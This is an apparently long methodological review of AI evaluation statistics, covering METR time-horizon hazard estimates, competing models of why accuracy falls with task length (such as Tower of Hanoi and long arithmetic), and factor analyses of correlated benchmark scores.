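All four accounts imply the same success curve, but METR's description is closest to the fourth. If each task had a constant hazard, big differences between tasks would make the pooled curve shallow, so a curve as steep as METR's requires a steeper curve within each task.

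The pattern also appears in systems other than GPT-5. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found a surplus of run sets in which every run succeeded or every run failed. This shows that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty for a system, or that runs of the same task have something else in common. Nguyen and Fithian treat runs as independent given the system's probability of success on the task. They attribute the extra agreement to features of the system-task pairing that ability and difficulty do not capture, such as the system's familiarity with a particular software library.

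### Zhao's estimates

Zhao estimated 1/w from METR's two public releases, the original and Time Horizon 1.1. Zhao fitted the logistic curve to single runs, counted how often two runs on the same task both succeeded, and found how far the curve had to move to match. The intervals come from 1,000 resamples of the task families. A 1/w above 1 indicates a falling hazard, and one below 1 indicates a rising hazard. The last column uses only pairs of runs that started in different batches, at least an hour apart.

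| System and release | 1/w from all pairs (95% interval) | 1/w from different batches (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.48) | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.54) |
| GPT-5, 1.1 | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.76) | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.82) |
| Claude 4 Opus, 1.1 | 0.74 (0.51 to 1.07) | 0.67 (0.37 to 1.19) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 1.1 | 0.53 (0.29 to 0.93) | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.05) |

In Zhao's main analyses, no system has an interval entirely above 1, so the repeated runs do not support the claim that hazards fall. Zhao rightly calls this a failure to detect falling hazards, not evidence against them.

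The evidence for rising hazards is mixed. Zhao concentrates on systems with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. In the original release, all five such systems have intervals below 1 when the runs come from different batches. In the newer release, nine of the ten such systems have intervals below 1 when all pairs of runs are used, but only three of the five for which Zhao could compare runs from different batches do. When Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten intervals lay entirely below 1.

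The median of 1/w over all eligible systems in the newer release was 0.66 on the full set of tasks, 0.78 on tasks with measured times and 0.98 on tasks with estimated times. The median is lower for the full set than for either part, so mixing the two kinds of task may itself create some of the apparent rise. However, the three medians cover different sets of systems, and Zhao could not identify the cause.

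The results in a preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría agree in direction with those from the full set. In the preprint, the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the single-run horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. Zhao converts the observed ratios to values of 1/w of about 0.61 and 0.63. The preprint uses the same METR data, so it is not independent confirmation.

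#### What could distort them

Correlated runs are the most obvious threat to the method. If a server fault makes all of a task's runs fail together, the runs agree more often than the task's difficulty would explain, and the extra agreement looks like a rising hazard. In one of Zhao's calculations, a correlation of 0.1 lowered the estimate to 0.37 when the true value was 0.5. For the strongest systems in the original release, a correlation of 0.57 to 0.77 would be needed to bring the estimates up to 1. That seems high, but the data can't exclude it. Zhao's estimate of the excess correlation within batches for this group was 0.17, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.82. Comparing runs from different batches removes the effect of faults confined to one batch, but not of faults that persist across batches.

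Several other errors could push the estimates up, towards a falling hazard. If evaluators rerun a task more often when a system tends to fail it, a true value of 1 is estimated as 1.14 in Zhao's example. Random error in the measured human times also inflates 1/w. Dropping the tasks that every system solves or that none solves gives an estimate of 1.69 for a true value of 1 in another example. Because these errors raise the estimates, they could have hidden a rising hazard, but they don't explain why the estimates are low.

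The conclusion about direction does not depend on hazards following a power of time. Zhao shows that if a task's average hazard up to each point never increases, the curve for two successes lies at least a factor of 2 to the left of the original. An estimate of 1/w clearly below 1 is therefore evidence against all such hazards, provided that the success curve is logistic in log time. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes casts doubt on that condition. But when Zhao left out tasks shorter than eight minutes, four of the five strongest systems in the original release and nine of the ten in the newer one still had intervals below 1, so the flat stretch does not seem to explain the result.

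Zhao's paper is recent and discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code. The main theorems follow in a few steps from long-established results, so they are easier to check than the estimates.

### Human time across tasks is not time within a task

Even a precise estimate of w would describe what happens inside a task only if a 30-minute task is like the first 30 minutes of a longer one. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. METR's results can't test it, because each task has only one length.

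Human time can be a poor measure of progress through a task. In METR's suite, AI systems' success rate hardly declines between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. If human time tracked progress through a task, AI systems would almost stop failing after the second minute and start failing again after the thirtieth. It is more plausible that the 30-minute tasks are easier per minute than the 2-minute ones.

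Differences between tasks can also look like a rising hazard within each task. With w = 2, doubling a task's length multiplies its cumulative hazard by four. This could be because errors accumulate, making each minute of a task riskier than the one before, or because longer tasks are harder throughout. If each task has a constant hazard proportional to its total length, a two-hour task is twice as risky per minute as a one-hour task from the first minute, and its cumulative hazard is also four times as large. Both explanations give the same probability for every pattern of successes and failures, including repeated runs. If errors accumulate, a developer would improve error recovery in long sessions, but this would help less if longer tasks were harder throughout.

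An evaluator can observe the hazard within a run directly by recording when the event happens. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for a different event, an agent's first decision to make a claim, which ends its episode. It records the step at which each agent claims, up to a limit of 20, and uses a regression to estimate the chance of claiming at each step among agents that have not yet claimed. Because time is counted in the agent's own steps, the analysis needs no prefix assumption. But the regression accounts only for the experimental condition and the model family. If other differences make some agents more prone to claim early, the estimated hazard can fall over the 20 steps even if no agent becomes less likely to claim.

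## Moving from an accuracy curve to a claim about mechanism

Each task in METR's suite has only one length, so a longer task is always a different task as well. Other researchers use tasks whose length they can set, such as reversing a list, adding two long numbers or solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Reversing a list of 200 digits takes the same kind of steps as reversing a list of 20, only more of them. A mixture of easy and hard tasks is therefore much less likely to explain the shape of the accuracy curve.

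Accuracy falls with length on these tasks too, and researchers have explained this in at least five ways.

| Account | Expected curve | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Every step has the same independent chance of error | Exponential decline | More reliable steps, but not splitting the task |
| Small errors build up until they cross a threshold | High accuracy, then a steep fall | Splitting the task |
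| Only a few decisive steps matter | Slower than exponential decline | Checking the decisive steps |
| The system cannot reason beyond some complexity | High accuracy, then a steep fall | Little, once the task is too complex |
| The system cannot or will not write so long an answer | High accuracy, then a steep fall | A shorter answer format |

Three of the accounts predict the same shape, so a curve of that shape would count against the other two but could not distinguish among the three. To distinguish them, researchers need to either change the task in a way that makes the accounts predict different results or record where the first mistake occurred in each run.

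### What the curves exclude

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested the constant error rate on three repetitive tasks. In the simplest, the AI system replaces every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. The other two are adding long numbers and multiplying strings of Pauli operators, symbols from quantum mechanics that combine by fixed rules. Five systems worked without tools, usually on 100 problems at each length, which gave 19 curves. On all 19, the exponential fitted worse than a two-parameter curve, by at least 35 points on a version of the AIC that allows for ten problems sharing a prompt. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short strings and then fell more steeply than an exponential can. It reached 50% at anything from 7 letters to 344 digits, depending on the system and the task. (The systems in this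 and the following experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so these lengths say little about newer ones.)

Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different steps are not independent. But the curves show only that the error rate per step rises with length. Suppose a system is right on 90% of 10-step tasks and 50% of 20-step tasks. The first figure implies an error rate of 1.05% per step, which would give 81% on the longer tasks. If the rate on the longer tasks is 3.4% per step, independent errors give 50%. Errors that cluster at an unchanged rate would push accuracy above 81%, because the same number of mistakes would fall in fewer answers.

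To describe the steep fall, they use a double-exponential law for a task of n steps:

accuracy = exp(−e × n × g^(n−1))

Here e is the error rate for a single step and g is the factor by which that rate grows with each added step. With e at 0.05% and g at 1.02, accuracy is 94% at 50 steps, 70% at 100 and 24% at 150. In the paper's own comparison, this double-exponential law fitted best on only three of the 19 curves. A stretched exponential (also called a Weibull curve) fitted best on 14, and a logistic curve on two. The gaps between these laws were large on some curves, up to about 160 points, but no law fitted best on every curve, so probably none of them is exactly right. The choice of law hardly affects the estimated length at which accuracy crosses 50%. The four laws tested gave estimates within 15% of each other on every curve, and typically within 6%.

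Hou and colleagues also offer a mechanism borrowed from the physics of magnets, in which success or failure at each position influences every other position with a random strength. Under this mechanism, accuracy falls steeply if the typical strength stays the same as the task gets longer, but not if it shrinks with length, as physicists usually assume. They state that they assumed the strength stays the same and that the mechanism remains an open question.

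The third account in the table comes from Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They are answering a well-known argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that systems writing one token after another are doomed on long outputs, since even a 1% error rate per token leaves a 100-token answer entirely right only 37% of the time. They propose that k of the n tokens are decisive and have a higher error rate than the rest:

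accuracy ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_other)^(n−k)

They expect e_other to approach zero as context accumulates, and k to grow more slowly than n. Accuracy then falls as a power of n if k grows with the logarithm of n, and levels off if k stops growing. In support, they cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together, so they have no fitted curves. It would also be hard to separate k from e_key in such a fit, because a higher value of one can offset a lower value of the other, much like the step rate and the error rate in the half-life example.

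The letter-replacement results do not refute this proposal, but the number of decisive tokens cannot fully explain falling accuracy. Every letter counts in that task, so k equals n and the formula reduces to the exponential, which does not fit the results.

### A threshold for accumulated noise

A transformer, the architecture behind these systems, bases each new token on a combination of earlier ones, weighted by a mechanism called attention. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that small errors in these weights cause the mistakes on long repetitive tasks. Each step of an addition needs only two digits and a carry, but the system also gives some weight to the other digits, so the total error can grow as the number of other digits increases.

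The derivation compares the system with an imagined one of the same architecture that never makes a mistake on the task. Just before choosing a token, each of the two has an internal vector, and the difference between the vectors is the error. Because a system picks the token nearest to its vector, it still writes the right one as long as the error is shorter than some threshold τ. The whole answer is therefore right if even the largest error along the way stays below τ. Raju and Netrapalli assume that this largest error has q components, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²c^(2α), where c is the length of the task. The result is

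accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc^(2α))) / Γ(q/2)

with r = qσ²/τ². Here γ(s, y) is the integral of t^(s−1)e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(s) is the same integral taken to infinity. They fix α at 1, which leaves two parameters to fit. They interpret r as a noise rate per token and q as the number of directions in which the system can plausibly go wrong. With q = 2, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)), which stays close to 100% for short tasks and eventually falls with the square of the length.

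They tested the formula on eight tasks:

- reversing a list
- applying a chain of simple linear formulas
- choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum
- writing the first c moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi
- ordinary addition
- addition by a prescribed procedure
- binary addition
- multiplying a long number by 7,869

The three AI systems were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. There were usually 200 runs at each length, and about 200,000 prompts in total. The formula followed the measured accuracy closely in most of the 24 combinations. It overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists, and it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the errors were erratic.

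Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro switches between methods of addition as the numbers get longer. They wrote a prompt that avoids the word "addition" and tells Pro to split the numbers into digits, reverse them, pair them up, add each pair and carry. The formula then fitted Pro as well. This result supports their explanation, but the prompt also makes Pro write out its intermediate results, which could have removed the erratic errors in some other way.

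A second intervention has the same weakness. If attention to the wrong digits causes the errors, labels that mark each digit's place should reduce them. When prompted to treat each number as a polynomial, with a power of x marking each digit's place, Flash multiplied more accurately than Pro did with the ordinary prompt. However, the new prompt also breaks the multiplication into smaller written steps, which should help under several of the rival accounts too.

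### An exponent that the data do not determine

Much of the proposed mechanism depends on the value of α. If the errors from irrelevant tokens are uncorrelated, they partly cancel, the variance of their sum grows in proportion to length, and α is 1/2. If the errors are correlated, they add up, the variance grows with the square of the length, and α is 1. Raju and Netrapalli report that both values fit comparably well. Averaged over all tasks and systems, their measure of misfit was 0.49 for each, compared with 0.71 at α = 0.25 and 0.61 at α = 2. The lowest misfit was 0.48, at α = 0.74, which would mean that the errors are partly correlated.

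The next table shows how a larger q can make up for a smaller α. The first curve has r = 0.0001 and q = 2, and the second has r = 0.0092 and q = 6. The exponential crosses 50% at the same length as the first curve.

| Length | α = 1, q = 2 | α = 1/2, q = 6 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.2% | 95.8% | 74.9% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 63.3% | 56.1% |
| 200 | 22.1% | 22.5% | 31.5% |
| 400 | 6.1% | 5.0% | 9.9% |

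With 200 runs at each length, the 95% interval is about ±3 percentage points at the top of the first two curves and ±7 in the middle. The results would easily exclude the exponential, but the two values of α would be hard to tell apart.

Raju and Netrapalli say they chose α = 1 because it gives values of q that are easier to interpret. In the chain of linear formulas, every correct value lies between −9 and 9, so at most 19 answers are plausible at each step, and the fitted q was 1.0 for Pro, 2.8 for DeepSeek and 13.9 for Flash. With α = 1/2, the values of q covered a much wider range. Ease of interpretation is a sensible reason for a convention, but it is not evidence that the errors are correlated.

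The interpretation of q also runs into trouble elsewhere in their results. A binary digit can be wrong in only one way and a decimal digit in nine, so q should be smaller for binary addition. The fitted values were 9.5 for Flash and 5.2 for DeepSeek in binary, but 1.5 and 2.3 in decimal. (Systems may read or write several digits as one token, which would allow more wrong answers per step, but this applies to decimal numbers too.)

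### Collapses and jumps that come from the scale

How suddenly accuracy appears to fall depends partly on how the researcher measures length. The shortest solution of a Tower of Hanoi with N disks has 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. With a constant 1% error rate per move, a system would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. A plot of accuracy against the number of disks would look like a collapse, even though the system is equally reliable at every move.

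Researchers argued over similar arithmetic in 2022 and 2023, when some reported that language models had "emergent abilities", skills that were absent in smaller models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. Critics replied that the scoring could produce such jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If accuracy per token rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99% as models get larger, and errors are independent, the share of correct answers rises from about 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%.

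Researchers can tell whether something new appeared or each token just became more reliable from scores for single tokens, but not from scores on whole answers, which don't record the individual steps. The jump still matters if the improvement per token is gradual, since someone who needs a correct sum has little use for nine correct digits out of ten.

### Changing the format of a puzzle

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) inferred a limit on reasoning from falling accuracy. They used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to test AI systems that write out their reasoning before they answer. Every system's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some puzzle size. Near that point, the systems also began to write less reasoning, although most were far below their 64,000-token limit.

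A constant error rate per move does not explain the fall in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If its accuracy with five disks was 95%, a constant error rate would give 66% with eight disks, which take 255 moves. But at eight disks and above, almost none of the solutions in its reasoning were correct.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came from the design of the tests. Claude Opus wrote most of this short comment. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) say in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* that it began as a joke, but they consider some of its objections legitimate.

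One of these objections concerns River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is present. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had counted systems as failing at impossible tasks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the difficulty did not come from size alone. The objection does not apply to the earlier finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

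Lawsen also blames the length of the answers. But at about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and most systems failed before nine. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the systems stop early to keep their answers short, citing an output in which one wrote that it would stop for this reason. This explanation predicts the same accuracy curve as a limit on reasoning, so only a change of answer format can test it.

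Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Several systems, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate the accuracy precisely. The result shows that the systems can produce the method, but not that they could carry it out for thousands of moves. They may also have remembered the program from their training data.

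Dellibarda Varela and colleagues shortened the answers in another way, by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time from the current position. It still began to fail at around eight disks, in ten trials per size. This suggests that the length of a single reply isn't the only cause. It doesn't establish a limit on reasoning, because the system still has to get all 255 moves for eight disks right, and small errors could accumulate across the short replies. Two copies of the system taking turns did worse and struggled from four disks on. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal, which looks more like a failure to plan than an error in writing down a move.

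The remaining intervention was to supply the algorithm. When Shojaee and colleagues put it in the prompt, accuracy collapsed at about the same size as before. They took this as further evidence of a limit, since the systems could not follow the steps they were given. Raju and Netrapalli also supplied an algorithm and found a similar fall, but they argued that a system with the algorithm no longer needs to reason, so accumulated noise must be the cause. Both experiments show that finding the algorithm was not the main obstacle, but they do not show why the systems execute it unreliably. The good fit of the noise formula cannot settle this, because other curves with a plateau and a steep fall might fit equally well.

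### Records of single steps, and interventions on length

Shojaee and colleagues also recorded the first wrong move in each solution, which a curve of overall accuracy does not show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. The shortest solutions to these two puzzles begin with the same 1,023 moves, so the early moves were no harder with twelve disks. If the risk of error depended only on how many moves the system had already written, it would have been the same in both puzzles over those moves. The difference could be due to chance, because the point of first failure can vary widely between runs. If it is not, the stated size of the puzzle affected how the system approached it. The system may have used a different method or taken shortcuts because it expected a long answer.

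Splitting a task is another useful test, because it should not help if the error rate is constant. Hou and colleagues tried this on the multiplication of Pauli strings, where systems can work on the parts separately. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the length at which accuracy reaches 50% rose from about 80 symbols to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit when recombining the parts. When all its partial results were correct, it combined them correctly only 82% of the time with two parts and 76% with three. Hou and colleagues could identify this cause because they had recorded every stage.

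Pro's gain from splitting confirms that the error rate rises with length, but splitting shortens both the text the system reads and the answer it writes, so we can't tell which of them matters. In the Tower of Hanoi task that Raju and Netrapalli used, the prompt always describes ten disks and only the number of requested moves changes. Accuracy also fell as that number rose, so the decline does not require a longer prompt.

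Malek and colleagues instead added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic word problems, which lengthened the prompt without adding any calculation. Systems then sometimes overlooked the statements they needed, so a longer prompt can cause errors even when the calculation stays the same. In most of their other tasks, as they point out, the amounts of reading and calculation grow together, so the fall in accuracy cannot be attributed to either.

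Another experiment varied how familiar a problem looked. The researchers made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. AI systems that solved the originals often failed on these trivial versions, in many cases by repeating steps from the original solution. For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also rewrote the trivial version with the same logic in a new setting, for example replacing chameleons that change colour with football fans who change teams. Every system did better on the rewritten versions, so the failures came at least partly from memorised solutions rather than an inability to do the reasoning.

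## Deciding whether correlated scores show one ability or several

AI systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests and proposed a single general ability to explain it. Some analysts have drawn a similar conclusion about AI systems. But other explanations predict the same correlations, and a developer who wants to know whether training on one kind of task will help with others would reach different conclusions depending on which explanation is right.

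### Fitting a factor model

A factor model treats each benchmark score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus a part unique to that benchmark. If z is a system's score in standard deviations from the average, then

z = λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂ + … + u

The F's are the system's values on the factors, the λ's are the benchmark's loadings, and u is the unique part. When the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the sum of the products of their loadings. The analyst chooses the number of factors, and software searches for the loadings whose implied correlations come closest to the observed ones.

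Many analysts use parallel analysis to choose the number of dimensions. They calculate the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much variance each successive dimension accounts for, and keep the dimensions whose eigenvalues exceed those obtained from a table of random numbers of the same size.

Principal component analysis is a related method that has no separate terms for the unique parts. It finds the weighted sum of scores with the most variance, then the one with the most variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The percentages of variance explained by the two methods are not directly comparable. If ten benchmarks all correlate at 0.6, the first principal component captures 64% of the total variance. A single factor accounts for 60% of the total variance and 100% of the variance that the benchmarks share.

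### What the analyses found

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). They had only 29 systems for 27 tasks, and the model fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70 against a conventional minimum of 0.9.

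Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, expected to find a general ability with four narrower ones beneath it, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. A single-factor model fitted poorly, although parallel analysis recommended one factor. They settled on a general factor plus a narrower one for knowledge and reading, and allowed three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what these factors explain. Because they chose this structure after seeing the results, it needs to be tested on new data.

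In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) described the leading three principal components as general, reasoning and programming capability. These three components together captured about 97% of the variance.

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, limited to newer benchmarks and to systems with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance, and a second was borderline significant. Systems scored high on the second if they did well at agentic tasks but poorly at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch filled in missing scores from those of similar systems, which may have strengthened the correlations.

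Three analyses kept a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from the firm Artificial Analysis. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a later set of scores that includes four benchmarks of professional or agentic work. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used five well-known benchmarks. But Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, kept five factors for 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems.

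| Analysis | Systems | Tests | Largest factor or component | Number kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of total variance | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of total variance | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% of total variance | 3 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance | 5 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance | 1 |
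| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of total variance | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% of total variance | 1 |

The number of factors found depends on the tests and on the rule for keeping factors. Zhu mentions a study by Maimon and colleagues that used other rules and found eight factors across 60 systems and 44 benchmarks.

Parallel analysis is also a demanding rule when one dimension dominates, because the eigenvalues always add up to the number of benchmarks. In Zhu's data the first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of 12, which left 2.47 for the other eleven. The second needed to be 1.57 to count, but it was 0.91. To see whether the discarded dimensions were only noise, Zhu predicted each professional or agentic benchmark from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with linear methods but reversed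 with tree-based methods, which predicted less well overall. One dimension therefore summarizes these scores well, but probably not completely.

### Rotating the factors

In a model with several factors, different sets of factors can fit the same correlations equally well, even after the zero point, unit and sign of each scale are fixed. Suppose two coding benchmarks correlate at 0.80 with each other, as do two mathematics benchmarks, and each coding benchmark correlates at 0.48 with each mathematics benchmark. Three different sets of factors reproduce these correlations exactly.

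| Interpretation | Loadings of coding benchmarks | Loadings of mathematics benchmarks | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general ability, and a leaning towards coding over mathematics | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.80 and −0.40 | 0 |
| Two unrelated abilities that each benchmark uses in different amounts | 0.85 and 0.28 | 0.28 and 0.85 | 0 |
| A coding ability and a mathematics ability that tend to go together | 0.89 and 0 | 0 and 0.89 | 0.6 |

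Each row results from rotating the axes of the same two-dimensional space, so all three give the same predictions. The size of the largest factor also depends on the choice of axes. The general ability accounts for 80% of the shared variance, while the two unrelated abilities account for 50% each.

Software applies a rotation by convention. Principal component analysis gives the first component as much variance as possible, so the rest are usually contrasts like the one Epoch found. Rotating Epoch's two components might instead give an agentic ability and an ability for vision and mathematics. Burnell and colleagues used a rule that favours loadings near zero and allows correlated factors. They report very similar results with a rule that keeps the factors uncorrelated, but both rules favour solutions in which each task loads on few factors, so their agreement does not show that such a solution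 is the right description. An analyst can avoid choosing a rotation by specifying beforehand which tests measure which ability. The data can contradict that specification, as happened with the four abilities that Ilić and Gignac expected.

### How curved scales create extra factors

A factor model assumes that scores change linearly with ability, but benchmark scores level off near 0% and 100%. Suppose five systems have abilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a logistic curve converts ability into a score. An easy benchmark of difficulty −2 gives them 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. A hard one of difficulty 2 gives 2%, 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%. Ability completely determines both scores, but they correlate at only 0.79, because the weak systems differ most on the easy benchmark and the strong ones differ most on the hard benchmark. With several easy and several hard benchmarks, a linear analysis would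 find a second factor that reflects only difficulty.

Analysts can check for this by using ranks or by straightening the scores with a logit transformation. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of the shared variance rose from 74.5% on raw scores to 94.5% with ranks and 91.8% with the logit transformation. Kearns's data showed the opposite change with a similar transformation. The largest factor had 72% of the shared variance on raw scores, but the two largest had 41% and 36% in a model that used transformed scores and accounted for each system's size, measured by its number of parameters (weights). Kearns concludes that the dominant factor stood in for size. But transformed scores without the size term gave almost the same shares, 41% and 37%, so the size term cannot explain the split.

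### Four explanations of the same correlations

Suppose an analyst has settled all these choices and finds that every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.6. One general ability explains this if every benchmark has a loading of 0.775 on it, because 0.775 × 0.775 ≈ 0.6.

Spearman attributed the pattern of correlations between human test scores to a general factor. Godfrey Thomson proposed a different explanation in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916). According to *A gaggle of g's*, a critical history of their dispute, Thomson started from dice experiments meant to show that overlapping groups of factors can produce the same pattern. In the later version of his explanation, each test draws on a sample of many small, independent elements.

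Suppose there are 1,000 independent skills, all equally variable across systems, and each benchmark score is the sum of a random 600. Two benchmarks then share about 360 skills, so their correlation is about 360/600, or 0.6. If two benchmarks draw different fractions p and q of the skills, their correlation is √p × √q. A single-factor model also makes each correlation the product of two loadings, one for each benchmark. If the scores are also normally distributed, both explanations predict the same distribution of scores, so the scores alone can't distinguish them. An average over many benchmarks would predict new scores well in both cases. But in Thomson's case, the average would measure how many skills a system has, and no single ability would cause the scores.

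Skills could also correlate because they reinforce each other. Krakauer cites a 2006 proposal by van der Maas and colleagues that this happens as human abilities develop. In a simple version with ten skills, each skill's final level is its own independent level plus 8.1% of the sum of the other nine skills' final levels. Every pair of skills then correlates at 0.6, although there was no general ability at the start.

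The fourth explanation is a common cause outside the systems' abilities, such as training compute. If each score correlates at 0.775 with the logarithm of compute and the scores share nothing else, all pairs again correlate at 0.6. Shared training data or developers' decisions could have a similar effect. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where one ability governs unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" one, where developers must improve each ability separately and do so because customers want them all.

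These explanations differ in what they predict when a developer trains a system further on coding alone.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| One general ability | If the ability rises, all benchmarks improve |
| Many sampled skills | Benchmarks that use the trained skills improve |
| Mutual reinforcement | Coding improves first and other skills follow |
| Common cause | Only coding improves |

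If narrow training on coding improved only coding scores, a general ability could still explain the correlation, because the training may have changed only the part of the score unique to coding. A broad improvement would be harder to reconcile with a purely common cause.

### Removing the effect of size and time

Analysts can also test for a common cause by statistically adjusting for it. If compute alone produced the correlations, benchmarks would be uncorrelated among systems trained with equal compute. Kearns removed the effect of parameter count, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Compute could still explain more of the correlation than this drop suggests, because parameter count is an imperfect measure of compute. Systems of the same size can train on different amounts of data. Suppose compute fully explains a correlation of 0.6 between two benchmarks, and parameter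 count correlates with compute at 0.7 but has no effect of its own on scores. Removing the effect of parameter count would still leave a correlation of 0.43.

Zhu removed the effect of release date instead, which lowered the first factor's share of shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points has a 95% interval of −5.3 to 32.7, so it could be due to chance. With one entry per base model, the drop was 24.1 points. The share is also a poor measure of how much correlation remains. If every correlation fell from 0.6 to 0.1, a single factor would still account for all the shared variance.

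Even if adjusting for compute removed all the correlation between scores, that would not rule out a general ability, because extra compute might work by raising that ability. The result would show that compute matters, but not whether compute acts on one ability or many.

Scores on two benchmarks can correlate strongly just because newer systems do better on both. Suppose that old systems average 20% on each benchmark and new ones average 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points and no correlation within either group. With equal numbers of old and new systems, the benchmarks correlate at 0.9 overall. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns of this effect, since systems released years apart differ on almost any task.

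Krakauer compared shorter periods to see whether generality had changed. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variance among eight systems from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four systems from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that systems specialised in reasoning split the general factor, but acknowledges that four systems cannot confirm this. With only four systems, the first component would capture around 60% of the variance on average even if the four benchmarks were unrelated.

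### How many independent systems there are

The usual formulas treat AI systems as independent draws from a population, like people in a psychological study. Krakauer points out that AI systems aren't independent, because developers build each one to improve on earlier ones, train on overlapping data and work towards known benchmarks. Many are also variants of the same system. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 systems to 591 by removing those with similar scores or names. Less strict filters, which left 1,599 and 2,415 systems, gave similar results. This agreement doesn't show that the 591 are independent, since systems with different names can share a base model.

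Ruan and colleagues analysed 77 systems from 21 families. If all 77 were independent, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.73. If each family counted only once, the interval would run from 0.23 to 0.82. The correct width is probably between these two, and resampling whole families would give a fairer interval than resampling systems.

Missing results shrink the sample further. Epoch AI has published rank correlations for pairs of benchmarks with as few as five systems in common. Five of the 120 possible orders of five systems give a rank correlation of at least 0.9, so one high correlation across five systems is weak evidence.

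### Changes in training and differences between families

Burnell and colleagues found that systems with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions, scored higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language-modelling factor (−0.50). If tuning caused both changes, one factor is not enough for these tasks, because a single ability cannot rise and fall at once. However, the tuned systems also differed from the others in developer and date. Comparing the same systems before and after tuning would remove those differences.

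Epoch AI makes a similar argument about Claude. Anthropic focused on agentic coding, and its systems did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch calls this only a bit of evidence for the contingent world.

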